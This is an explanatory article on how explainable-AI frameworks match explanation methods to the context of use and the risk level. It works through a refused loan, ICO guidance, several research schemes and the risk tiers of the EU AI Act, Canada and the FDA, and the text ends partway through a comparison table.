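# How explainable AI frameworks link explanation methods to context of use and risk

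## What an explainability framework is

An explainability framework is a document or procedure for deciding which explanations an AI system should provide, for whom and under what conditions. It may be a law, a technical standard, a regulator's guidance or a research paper. Such frameworks are needed mostly because of machine learning. Developers choose a model's type and learning algorithm, but training sets its internal values, and a large neural network can have billions of them. People can inspect those values and still understand very little about why the model produced a particular output. Researchers have therefore devised explanation methods, which produce information about why a model gave an output or how it behaves in general. Many methods now exist, and they produce very different kinds of information, so someone has to decide which one suits a given situation.

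### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan. The model has learned from earlier customers how income, age and home address correlated with repayment. Given a new applicant's data, it outputs a number, say 0.794, representing a fairly high risk. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) uses a loan application as one of six scenarios for sorting the people around a machine-learning system by role, and *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) develops the example further.

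The applicant wants to know which factors counted against her and what she could change before applying again, not how the computer stores her income. The loan officer needs to know that 0.794 is a high figure, and then whether to act on it. The developer needs to find the variables inside the model that turn inputs into outputs so that she can correct its behaviour efficiently. A regulator wants to know whether the model has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk.

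IBM researchers used much the same situation in a public demonstration of their software. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes one credit model explained by a different method for each recipient. A data scientist gets a readable model of its overall behaviour, while a customer gets a justification of her own result. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) shows that the loan officer gets a set of past customers with similar profiles and their repayment records.

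The recipients' interests can also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a lender may fear an applicant who understands the model well enough to game it. A role is only a rough guide to what someone needs, because those needs can change over time. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when she starts using it, and the reasons for one patient's score later on. A loan officer's needs presumably change in the same way.

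In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) announced a fine of 492,000 euros against a financial company. The company's automated decisions had rejected several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit standing. When the customers asked for reasons, the company did not adequately meet its legal duties to inform them, according to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025).

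### What a framework joins

Four things affect which explanation each of these people should get. The first is the system's properties: what kind of model it is, what data it takes in, and whether the bank can inspect its internals or bought it from a vendor. The second is the context of use, which covers the task, the recipients, the time they have, the stakes and the applicable law. The third is the risk level, the category a framework gives the task according to the harm it could cause. The fourth is the explanation method itself.

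Frameworks usually consider context first, then risk, then method. The system's properties limit which methods are possible. ICO's *Part 2*, guidance for technical teams from the UK Information Commissioner's Office, starts with the use case, moves to supplementary tools for opaque models, and then covers delivering the explanation to the person concerned. Bank supervisors consider similar factors. *Why the biggest AI challenge may be explaining what it does*, from the Canadian supervisor OSFI, reports that participants at an industry forum agreed that the right level of explanation depends on what needs explaining and who needs it. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, adds two factors from the same Canadian work, which are how much is at stake in the use case and how complex the model is.

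Explainability can also affect a model's risk rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that supervisors' rules apply more intensively to riskier models, and that an opaque model in an important use will probably get a high risk rating. The explanation requirements are then strictest for the models that are hardest to explain.

### Kinds of explanation

If the bank's model is a short decision tree, the loan officer can follow its branches from income and debt to the refusal. A model like this is inherently interpretable because people can read its structure. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2020) defines an interpretable model as one that a person can read or inspect and analyse in parts, and favours scoring models along a spectrum over dividing them into two classes. That seems right, since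 a tree with thousands of branches is readable in principle but too large to read in practice.

A post hoc explanation is computed for a model that was not built to be understood directly. One such method, LIME, makes slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model, and fits a much simpler model to the results. Another, SHAP, gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. A counterfactual explanation shows a similar input for which the output would have been different. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of a mortgage that the bank would have approved if the customer's average debt had been 15% lower. Methods like LIME use a separate, simpler model to explain the output, so the applicant might get a clear and plausible reason that had little to do with her refusal. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) write in *Flexible and Context-Specific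 AI Explainability* that there is "no guarantee that the explanation actually matches the reality of the model".

A local explanation covers one output, and a global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, customers mostly want local explanations, while developers, validators and regulators are more concerned with global ones. Beaudouin and colleagues treat "local" and "post hoc" as synonyms, whereas Pérez-Cruz and colleagues divide post hoc techniques into local and global. It is better to treat "local" and "post hoc" as separate properties, because the short tree gives the applicant a local explanation that is not post hoc, and a post hoc technique can summarise an entire model.

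Documenting a system differs from explaining an output. A manual that covers the model's purpose, training data, accuracy and known weaknesses may serve the loan officer well, but it doesn't give the reason for this particular refusal. Courts and regulators have asked for both. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld a sentence in which the judge had consulted COMPAS, a program that scores the likelihood of reoffending. The court did not order disclosure of the source code, but it required documentation in the form of a written warning about the tool's limitations, including the population behind the scores. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that under the ICO's 2026 draft guidance on automated decisions, the person affected must instead receive "decision-specific information about the actual outcome", and a repeated privacy notice is not enough. The EU AI Act includes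 duties of both kinds.

### What authority a framework has

A bank can ignore a research paper. It cannot ignore a statute, and the other kinds of framework fall somewhere between.

Laws are binding, and breaking them has consequences, as the Hamburg company found. In the United States, Regulation B requires banks to give the "principal reasons" for denying a loan, whether or not an algorithm was involved. French law lets people ask for the parameters and weights behind a government decision about them, and the decision is void if the administration fails to say at the outset that it used an algorithm. The EU AI Act's requirements vary by risk level. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts the mandatory requirements for high-risk systems with the voluntary codes that the Act encourages for minimal-risk ones. Beaudouin and colleagues note that laws often require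 explanation without defining its form, which is one reason the other kinds of framework exist.

A technical standard is a specification that a standards body publishes, and it usually has force because someone else requires it. Beaudouin and colleagues write that customers may want explanations as part of safety certification, and that a safety-critical product that needs a certificate cannot go to market without one. This may matter more to the manufacturer than a vaguely worded law. In the car industry, for example, the functional safety standard ISO 26262 requires access to software components in safety-critical systems. A later draft, ISO/TR 4804, explicitly required machine-learning components to be explainable.

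Guidance gives a regulator's view of how to comply. *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*, which the ICO wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, sets out good practice and states that it is not a statutory code. The guidance has been under review since Parliament changed the underlying law in June 2025, and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions is to follow. But the ICO oversees data protection in the UK and has a statutory role in interpreting its requirements (ICO, *ADM impact assessment*, 2026), so a company that departs from the guidance should have a reason. Guidance from financial supervisors can be more direct. Under the rules of the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, a firm must not consider a model it has bought fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model.

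Research proposals have no official authority and rest only on their arguments and evidence. Many recent ones address legal requirements. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) scores explanation methods against the Act, and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes documentation that could help providers, who develop and market AI systems, inform deployers, who use them. Proposals sometimes gain authority later. The ICO's guidance began as a recommendation in an independent 2017 review, and the British government took up that recommendation the following year.

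### From sorting methods to starting with context

In the 1970s, programmers built expert systems from rules that people had written down. The rules became too complicated for users to follow, so researchers began working on ways to explain the results. Interest in explanation revived around 2016, when neural networks were widely used, the EU had adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and industry wanted to put learned models into safety-critical products.

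As new explanation methods appeared, surveys sorted them mostly by technique, such as whether a method needs access to the model's internals and whether it explains one prediction or the whole model. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) merged more than 50 such surveys into a single taxonomy. They called analysis of the use case essential but left it out of scope, arguing that people need to know the traits of the available methods before they can set sensible requirements. This argument has some merit, since a bank gains nothing by demanding a property that no method has. But the taxonomy doesn't show which traits matter to an applicant the bank has refused.

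Tomsett and colleagues had already started from the recipient of an explanation, as had Zednik. Atakishiyev and colleagues instead graded explanation systems on five levels, according to whether a system represents its explanations explicitly, offers alternatives, draws on knowledge of the recipient and allows interaction. The grading does not take harm or law into account, so a film recommender and a loan model could be on the same level.

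In March 2020, Beaudouin and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, economists and legal scholars in Paris, proposed a three-step framework that starts with harm and law.

### Context, tools, choice

The first step is to define the contextual factors, of which there are four kinds:

- *Audience*: who receives the explanation, how expert they are and how much time they have.
- *Impact*: what harm the algorithm could cause and how an explanation might help.
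- *Regulation*: which rules apply and which fundamental rights are at stake.
- *Operations*: whether the system needs explanations in order to work at all, for safety certification, say, or for users to trust it.

In the case of the refused loan, the applicant is a layperson with time to read an explanation, and the harm is serious but not physical. The lender must by law give reasons, which in the United States means the principal reasons, and the loan officer has to be able to rely on the score.

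The second step is to examine the technical tools. Beaudouin and colleagues divide them into post hoc approaches, which leave the model as it is, and hybrid approaches, which build explainability in. A developer taking a hybrid approach might change the training objective so that the model learns more readable internal methods, or use experts' rules to filter its outputs. The law also affects this step, because the French duty to disclose parameters and weights makes it hard for a government to base individual decisions on a neural network without adding an explanation tool.

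In step three, the designer chooses the global and local explanations that people will see. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues list the options in *Identifying the “Right” Level of Explanation in a Given Situation*, a shorter version of the paper. Global explanations include a user's manual and its level of detail, information about the training data and the learning objective, warnings about known biases, and access to source code. Local explanations include "what if" dashboards, displays of the main factors in a decision, layered explanations that let a user ask for more detail, and access to the log of an individual decision.

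More is not automatically better, because explanations cost something. The paper counts seven kinds of cost:

- *Design*: each application, and each country's rules, may need its own solution.
- *Accuracy*: a bank may settle for a weaker model because it is easier to explain. The paper's example is money laundering, where authorities seized less than 1% of criminal transfers and banks gave explainability as one reason for not adopting better detection models.
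- *Logs*: records of every decision are expensive to keep, and privacy law may require their deletion. An airport gate that stores no data about a failed face match cannot later tell the traveller why it stayed shut.
- *Trade secrets*: disclosure interferes with property that the law protects.
- *Security*: an explanation of a fraud detector also instructs fraudsters.
- *Future flexibility*: whoever gives a reason today is implicitly bound to apply it tomorrow.
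- *Innovation*: work on explanations delays products.

The designer rates each cost as low, medium or high and weighs it against the benefits, which generally grow with the potential harm. Finding out why a self-driving car crashed therefore justifies far more effort than finding out why a streaming service suggested a series. The best explanation is the one whose total social benefits exceed its total social costs by the most. For the loan, Regulation B would set a minimum, and the designer would weigh costs and benefits to decide what to add. The applicant would learn almost nothing from the source code, and disclosing it would have a real cost for the bank, but a dashboard that let her vary her income and debt might well be worth building.

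The method doesn't specify how many "medium" costs outweigh one "high" benefit, or how to compare an applicant's chance to contest a refusal with a small loss of accuracy across all the bank's loans, so two careful assessors could reach opposite conclusions. The loss of accuracy is also disputed. Atakishiyev and colleagues call the trade-off between accuracy and explainability "specious", and Beaudouin and colleagues expect hybrid methods to reduce the loss.

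Explanations owed to a person also may not belong in a calculation of social welfare at all. When teachers in Houston challenged an algorithm that ranked them, a federal court found in 2017 that they could not exercise their right to due process without a way to check their scores. The framework can accommodate a ruling like this because it treats law as a contextual factor, to be considered before any costs. Weighing then matters mainly where the law doesn't specify the form of the explanation, which is often the case given how most of these laws are worded.

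Beaudouin and colleagues assign the scoring to the system's operator, as part of an impact assessment. Because operators have an interest in concluding that explanations are expensive, they want an independent body to test the assessment for risky systems, make the resulting measures binding and audit compliance. For less risky systems, they would accept an internal committee.

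## Describing the context in which an AI system is used

"Context" can mean everything around a system, which is too broad to help a designer much. Before a bank can consider the context of its loan decisions, someone has to break it into questions, write down the answers, and work out how each answer changes the explanation. Beaudouin and colleagues group these questions under four headings. The ICO uses five and pairs them with a list of what an explanation can contain.

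### Six types of explanation

The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types:

- *Rationale*: the reasons for the decision, in accessible language.
- *Responsibility*: who develops and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
- *Data*: what data went into the decision, and how the system used it.
- *Fairness*: what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably.
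- *Safety and performance*: what the organisation did to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust.
- *Impact*: how the organisation considered and monitors the system's effects on individuals and on society.

Each type of explanation has a process-based part, which shows that the organisation followed good practice when it designed and ran the system, and an outcome-based part, which clarifies one particular decision. For a refused loan, the process-based part of the data explanation covers where the bank got its training records and how it checked their quality, while the outcome-based part covers which of the applicant's own data the model used, so that she can spot a wrong income figure. The responsibility explanation is strictly all process-based, but the ICO adds practical details such as how long a review takes and what the reviewer will consider. If a loan officer makes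 the final decision, the bank also has to explain how and why the officer reached it with the model's help.

The split resembles the difference between documenting a system and explaining an output. It also shows that technical methods such as SHAP and counterfactuals supply only a small part of an explanation, mainly the outcome side of the rationale. For most of the rest, the bank needs documents, test results and a team that can review decisions.

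### The ICO's five contextual factors

The ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* describes five factors that the regulator identified through its research, particularly with members of the public. It suggests which types of explanation to prioritise for each factor.

The *domain* is the setting or sector, and the ICO calls it perhaps the most crucial factor. People who apply for a mortgage expect reasons that match established lending standards. In safety-critical settings, people want the safety and performance explanation, and where discrimination is a common concern, they want the fairness explanation. Few people expect an online shop to document the safety of its recommendations, but the ICO still wants the shop to explain the basic rationale for them and who is responsible. Low-stakes systems can also have fairness problems, and the ICO gives the example of an advertising system that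 shows leadership jobs to men.

*Impact* is a decision's effect on the individual and on society. It can be a matter of life or death, or as minor as which ticket counter an airport system sends a traveller to. High impact is a reason to prioritise the fairness explanation, the safety and performance explanation, and the impact explanation. Rationale and responsibility explanations can matter just as much if the person could change the inputs or challenge the inferences. The ICO says there is "no hard and fast rule" and recommends that technical, policy, compliance and domain staff discuss each case together.

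The *data* factor covers whether the data are social or biological and whether the person can change them. A bank customer can change her spending before she applies again, but a patient can't change his genes. A rationale explanation is often useful to both. The customer is also likely to ask what data the bank used and whether it was fair to use them, so data and fairness explanations are the next priority. The patient may prefer to know what the result means for him and how reliable it is.

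*Urgency* shifts the emphasis from reasons to consequences. Someone who has to act quickly needs to know what happens next and whether the system is reliable, so the impact explanation and the safety and performance explanation come first.

The last factor is the *audience*, here mostly the people the decisions are about. If they know the subject, the organisation can be more confident that they will follow the rationale. Technically minded people will get more from the safety and performance explanation. People with neither kind of expertise may be better served by knowing whom to contact and that the system is safe, although a plain-language rationale can still help them. If the reasoning is very complex, they may prefer an expert such as a doctor to examine it for them. The ICO's general advice is to accommodate the needs of the most vulnerable recipients.

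These factors separate very different cases well, such as an urgent scan result and a refused loan, but are less help in choosing explanations within a single case. In the loan case, lending raises concerns about discrimination, so the domain factor prioritises fairness, along with a rationale that fits lending practice. The serious impact on the applicant adds the impact explanation and the safety and performance explanation. Her financial behaviour is social data, which adds the data explanation, and her lack of expertise adds the responsibility explanation. All six types are now priorities. The ICO says an organisation may not need to supply all of them, but it leaves the ranking to judgement.

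### Whether the guidance is still current

The guidance dates from May 2020 (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’*). It remains available during the review, and the statutory code that is to follow is late. The law firm Burges Salmon (2026) reported that regulations taking effect on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare the code, and expected it later that year. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions and its work on the code as forthcoming.

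The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the ICO promised the code would cover transparency and explainability, so the code could well replace some of the 2020 material. A statutory code would also carry more weight because, as Rijo (2026) points out in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, the regulator takes such codes into account when it enforces the law. But the regulator hasn't abandoned the older guidance. Rijo notes that in October 2026 it named the guidance among the documents on which it is building its approach to AI agents. Its 2026 draft on automated decisions is also consistent with the audience factor. In the draft, Inside Privacy reports, the regulator tells organisations to avoid "overly-technical or complex explanations" of algorithms.

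A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, with the same role and powers, according to the DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). A bank can reasonably use the five factors for now, but it should expect to revise anything it builds on them.

### Who, what and how

The ICO's scheme produces a list of content. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme in which the analyst answers three questions to arrive at a method and a format.

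The analyst identifies who needs the explanation and assigns them one of four roles, based on their domain knowledge, technical knowledge and goal. Developers want to debug and improve the model. Operators, such as doctors and bankers, use its outputs to make decisions. Validators, such as auditors, check it for fairness and compliance. Subjects, such as patients and customers, are affected by the results.

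When asking *what* needs explaining, the analyst considers four properties of explanation methods: whether a method is local or global, whether it relates inputs to outputs or traces the mechanism inside the model, whether it requires access to the model's internals, and how much time and computing power it needs. Dhar and colleagues suggest which methods suit which roles.

*How* should the explanation reach the recipient? The options are numbers, visual displays, text and interactive tools, and the analyst can combine them.

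The refused loan involves two of the roles. An analyst following the tables and advice from Dhar and colleagues would fill in the scheme as follows.

| | Applicant | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Subject | Operator |
| Knowledge of lending | Low | High |
| Technical knowledge | Low | Low |
| Goal | Understand, contest or come to trust the decision | Use the output to support a decision |
| Scope | This one output | This one output |
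| Focus | How inputs affect the output | How inputs affect the output |
| Access to model internals | Not required | Not required |
| Acceptable cost | Low | Low |
| Suggested method | Counterfactual | Counterfactual |
| Suggested format | Text or interactive tool | Visual display, text or interactive tool |

The applicant and the loan officer have different knowledge and goals, but they end up with the same explanation method, a counterfactual. It suits the applicant, because if she learns that a smaller debt would have got her the loan, she can pay some of it off or object that the bank has the wrong figure. The loan officer learns from the same explanation how much would have to change for the model's output to change. But to decide whether to rely on the score at all, he needs to know how often the model is wrong about applicants like this one, or how similar customers repaid their loans,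 and a counterfactual includes neither.

The goal row records this difference, but the suggested methods don't reflect it. An analyst who took the officer's goal seriously would have to depart from the suggestions. Dhar and colleagues allow this, since they describe the suggestions as starting points. The ICO's audience factor is more helpful here because it calls for giving staff who use a model explanations deep enough to let them reason from evidence and stay aware of the model's limitations.

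Dhar and colleagues apply their scheme to a hypothetical hospital, where a model predicts which patients with chronic heart failure will return within 30 days. The explanation is for a clinician with little time, and the hospital can run only methods that need little computing power. The researchers choose SHAP and present its values as a ranked bar chart with a one-sentence summary. In the chart, a recent emergency admission adds 0.24 to the patient's risk, low sodium adds 0.18 and high blood pressure adds 0.15.

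The example is useful mainly for the problems it reveals, some of which Dhar and colleagues discuss. Choosing the clinician as the recipient leaves out the patient, and "clinician" covers both a senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor, who may need different things. Dhar and colleagues do not mention that the summary sentence cites several earlier readmissions, which are not among the chart's top three factors, and omits high blood pressure, which is. They warn elsewhere that one common version of SHAP often needs hundreds of queries to the model, but do not note that this fits badly with the example's tight computing budget unless the hospital uses a faster version. No clinician took part, and they leave testing with real users to future work.

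### Asking the recipients

*Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa (Patel, 2026), presents a framework that includes asking the applicant what she wants to know. An analyst who only assigns her to the "subject" role has to guess. Patel spent 25 years as a manager in aerospace and manufacturing, and the framework borrows from how engineers establish product requirements.

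The analyst first identifies and recruits the people with a stake in the system, then interviews them to find out what information they would count as an explanation. The analyst then turns their answers into detailed requirements and looks for explanation methods that could meet them. Two classifications support this work. One draws on the social sciences and humanities and covers what people explain to each other and how. The other covers the available explanation methods.

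Patel tested the framework on a series of real crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot disengaged shortly before the car hit a stationary emergency vehicle. She interviewed 26 people, including pedestrians, drivers, legal experts, first responders and AI developers, and sorted their questions by what the system or its designers had done. One participant asked how the car perceived the scene, steered and braked, warned the driver and disengaged, and how its designers had trained it. Another asked about all of these except the warning and the disengagement, a difference that no list of roles would have predicted.

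Patel concludes that the framework can identify and classify varied needs and translate them into requirements and potential methods. However, Patel also designed the framework, and this proof of concept produced only a set of candidate methods. A harder test would be to build the explanations and show them to the people who had asked for them. A bank using this approach would interview refused applicants and loan officers before choosing a method. That takes more work than filling in a form, but it might have revealed the officer's interest in the model's error rate.

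### What counts as context

All these schemes include the recipient, but they disagree about how central the recipient is. The ICO treats the audience as one of five factors, of which the domain may matter most. Dhar and colleagues begin with the recipient and include the setting in their description of that person, so the hospital's time pressure is recorded as a fact about the clinician. Patel goes further. She accepts that the application and the situation shape an explanation, but finds that the needs of the people who ask for it come first.

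An analyst could often move an item from one heading to another without changing the result, but some differences have practical effects. Only the ICO explicitly asks whether the person can change the inputs, which largely determines whether a counterfactual is useful to her. Beaudouin and colleagues make regulation a contextual factor, while the ICO covers legal duties separately and Dhar and colleagues discuss them mainly in connection with auditors and accountability. An American bank that used only the three questions might therefore design the applicant's explanation without noting that the law entitles her to the principal reasons. Severity of harm has its own heading in the ICO's scheme and in that of Beaudouin and colleagues, but it is not one of the three questions.

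The same item can have different effects in different schemes. In the ICO's scheme, urgency changes the content of the explanation, because people in a hurry want consequences and reassurance more than reasons. For Dhar and colleagues, it mainly changes the format and the cost, so a clinician still gets reasons, but in a chart readable at a glance. The ICO's recipient here is a person affected by a decision, while Dhar and colleagues' is a professional who makes one. Both approaches seem sensible for their recipients, but applying either to everyone would lead to mistakes.

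A written description also records the context at only one moment, but recipients learn and circumstances change. Patel therefore recommends consulting people at least twice, first when setting the requirements and again during testing and deployment, to check that the developers have built the right thing. The ICO similarly advises organisations to consider its factors at every stage of preparing an explanation.

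### Whether two analysts would agree

If context determines the right explanation, two competent analysts who apply the same scheme to the same system should reach similar requirements. Neither the ICO's account of its factors nor the paper by Dhar and colleagues reports a test of this. The evaluation described in Patel's abstract examined whether the framework could produce requirements at all, not whether analysts would agree on them. So how closely analysts agree is unknown, but there are reasons to expect them to differ.

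With the ICO's factors, the disagreement would probably be about which types of explanation to put first. Both analysts could record the same facts about the loan and find all six types relevant, but rank them differently.

Analysts using the three questions could choose different explanations because the scheme's own advice is inconsistent. Dhar and colleagues' table of formats assigns visual displays to developers, validators and operators, but their text also recommends them for subjects. One analyst could give the applicant a chart and another could decide not to, and both could cite the paper in support. The advice on methods is also inconsistent. The paper's table matches the class of methods that includes SHAP with developers and validators, but the hospital example gives SHAP to a clinician, on the grounds that good presentation will make it accessible.

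Patel's framework depends less on the analyst's assumptions and more on who takes part. Two acquaintances helped her recruit half of the 26 participants. This is normal for a qualitative study, but another team would have talked to different people and might have heard different questions. The analyst must also interpret the transcripts, which Patel did by hand with some help from a large language model.

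People who agreed on the requirements could still disagree on the explanation. In Patel's example, a specification that calls for a seat, leg-like supports and a certain height could produce a plain wooden chair, a recliner or a wheelchair. A requirement that the applicant should understand why the bank refused her could be met in at least as many ways.

A trial would be fairly easy to run. Several teams could receive the same description of a lending system, complete the same scheme separately and compare their results. Some differences would be harmless, since a counterfactual and a short list of reasons might serve a refused applicant equally well. A more serious difference would arise if one team gave her the reasons for her refusal while another gave her only the bank's record of testing the model. Under the ICO's scheme, both teams could cite a contextual factor to support their choice.

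## Assigning a risk level to an AI task

Many frameworks reduce the stakes of a task to a single category, the risk level, which determines how much someone has to explain. The EU AI Act sets the level by listing uses in the law. Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire and adds up points. For AI models that supply evidence about drugs, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed that an assessor rate two factors and combine them in a matrix.

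### The EU's categories

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) describes four risk categories under the EU AI Act. Systems with unacceptable risk, such as certain forms of social scoring, are illegal. High-risk systems must meet extensive requirements. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Minimal-risk systems, including spell checkers and recommendation features, have no specific requirements. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* lists only three levels, because legal scholars have argued that limited risk is not a separate level. Their view makes sense, since the transparency duties also apply to a high-risk system that chats with people.

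A system's risk level depends mainly on its intended purpose. This is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. The provider first assesses the risk level, and national market surveillance authorities supervise this assessment.

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May to help providers. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

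### High risk through a product

Article 6(1) of the Act covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A system is high-risk under this article if it meets two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the laws listed in Annex I, which include those on medical devices, toys, lifts and cars. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks whether it complies with the law.

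Software can be a safety component because its purpose is to prevent harm or because its failure would cause danger. The European Commission gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because a fault would only cause discomfort or a higher bill.

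Some product laws let a manufacturer check its own product if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU has recognised for this purpose. Choosing that option does not lower the risk level.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, user assistance or performance no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The legislators acknowledged that the old definition was too unclear for providers to tell whether their systems qualified. They also moved most requirements for AI in machinery from the Act to machinery law.

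### High risk through a listed use

Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. They fall into eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only specific uses within each area are high-risk. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it under certain conditions and has to review it every year.

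The refused loan falls under point 5(b), which covers systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit scores. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) draws several boundaries around this entry. A system that scores applicants for mortgages or ordinary consumer credit is high-risk, but one used only for leisure or travel loans is not, because the Commission doesn't consider those loans essential. The entry also excludes fraud detection and separate systems that only set interest rates, though it covers a model that assesses both creditworthiness and price.

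Very similar models could therefore be used to refuse one applicant a mortgage and another a holiday, but only the mortgage model would be high-risk. If the provider intends one model for both uses, the whole system is high-risk.

A tool that shows applicants how their answers may affect their chances of approval also falls outside point 5(b), as long as it is not used in the assessment. A bank could therefore offer a "what if" dashboard without creating a second high-risk system.

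### The exemption and its limit

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system with a listed use if the system is intended for one of four kinds of task:

- *A narrow procedural task*, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- *Improving a completed human activity*, such as flagging contradictions in a finished report.
- *Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them*, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. The system must not replace or influence the completed assessment without proper human review.
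- *A preparatory task*, such as giving a benefits official the relevant legal provisions.

The European Commission wants authorities to interpret these conditions narrowly. A system that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" makes a value judgement, so its task is more than procedural. A system that recommends an outcome in a specific case does more than preparatory work. Providers also can't avoid the high-risk level by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules if the modules together materially influence a decision.

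The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. Personal credit scoring does this, so a bank can't exempt it as preparation for a loan officer's decision. The rule applies even when the people profiled aren't the ones the decision is about. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that looks for unusual hiring decisions loses the exemption because it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics in the process.

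Adding a human reviewer does not lower the risk level either. Human involvement can help show that the system's task is one of the four, but a credit score has the same purpose even if the loan officer signs off on the decision.

A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration, but the law firm Cooley reports that Parliament and the Council rejected this and agreed on a simpler procedure instead. Authorities can re-examine the classification and penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

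### When the rules apply

The requirements for high-risk systems are not yet in application. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 sets two dates:

- *2 December 2027* for stand-alone systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- *2 August 2028* for systems in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The original date was 2 August 2027.

The European Union postponed the requirements because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market before these dates is exempt until its design changes significantly. A private bank that started using a credit model in November 2027 could therefore keep it indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design did not change significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply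 by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

### Canada's questionnaire

In Canada, federal departments score their own systems. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone receives a benefit. Before using one, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The 2025 version had 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the type of decision, its impact and the data.

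The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score. The tool then totals the points for mitigation, which includes consultation and safeguards. If the department has earned at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels applies.

| Level | Score | Expected impact |
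|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely to be reversible and short-term |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse and ongoing |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual |

A system with a raw score of 55% is at Level III, but the deduction lowers its score to about 47%, which puts it at Level II. The department would get no deduction if it earned only 79% of the mitigation points. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the provider must put safeguards in place because the system is high-risk, and they don't change its level.

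Adding up points also lets low scores on some questions offset high scores on others. A simple system that uses little data could score low overall even if its mistakes seriously harmed a few people. The advantage of the questionnaire is that it leaves a record of the answers, so an outsider can see which ones raised the score and challenge them.

### The FDA's matrix

The FDA described its matrix in draft guidance in January 2025. The guidance applies when a company uses an AI model to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug or biological product. The company first defines the question the model will help answer and the model's context of use, meaning its role and scope. The company then rates two factors.

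*Model influence* is how much the model's evidence counts relative to other evidence on the question. *Decision consequence* is how serious a wrong decision would be. Model risk rises with either factor, and a riskier model needs stronger evidence that its results are credible.

In one FDA example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay in hospital for monitoring. The model's influence and the consequences of a wrong decision are both high, so the model risk is high. In another, a model checks whether vials contain the right volume of a drug. A wrong volume could harm patients, but the manufacturer also tests a sample of vials independently. This lowers the model's influence, so the risk is medium.

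The matrix is flexible, but it has no numerical scale for either factor, so two assessors could agree on all the facts about the vials and still disagree about how much the independent testing reduces the model's influence.

### Three tasks compared

Few tasks fall within the scope of all three schemes. The table shows how each scheme would treat a loan refusal, a product recommendation and tumour detection in medical scans.

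| | Loan refusal | Product recommendation | Tumour detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk, as a listed use | Minimal risk for an ordinary online shop | High-risk, as a medical device that needs third-party assessment |
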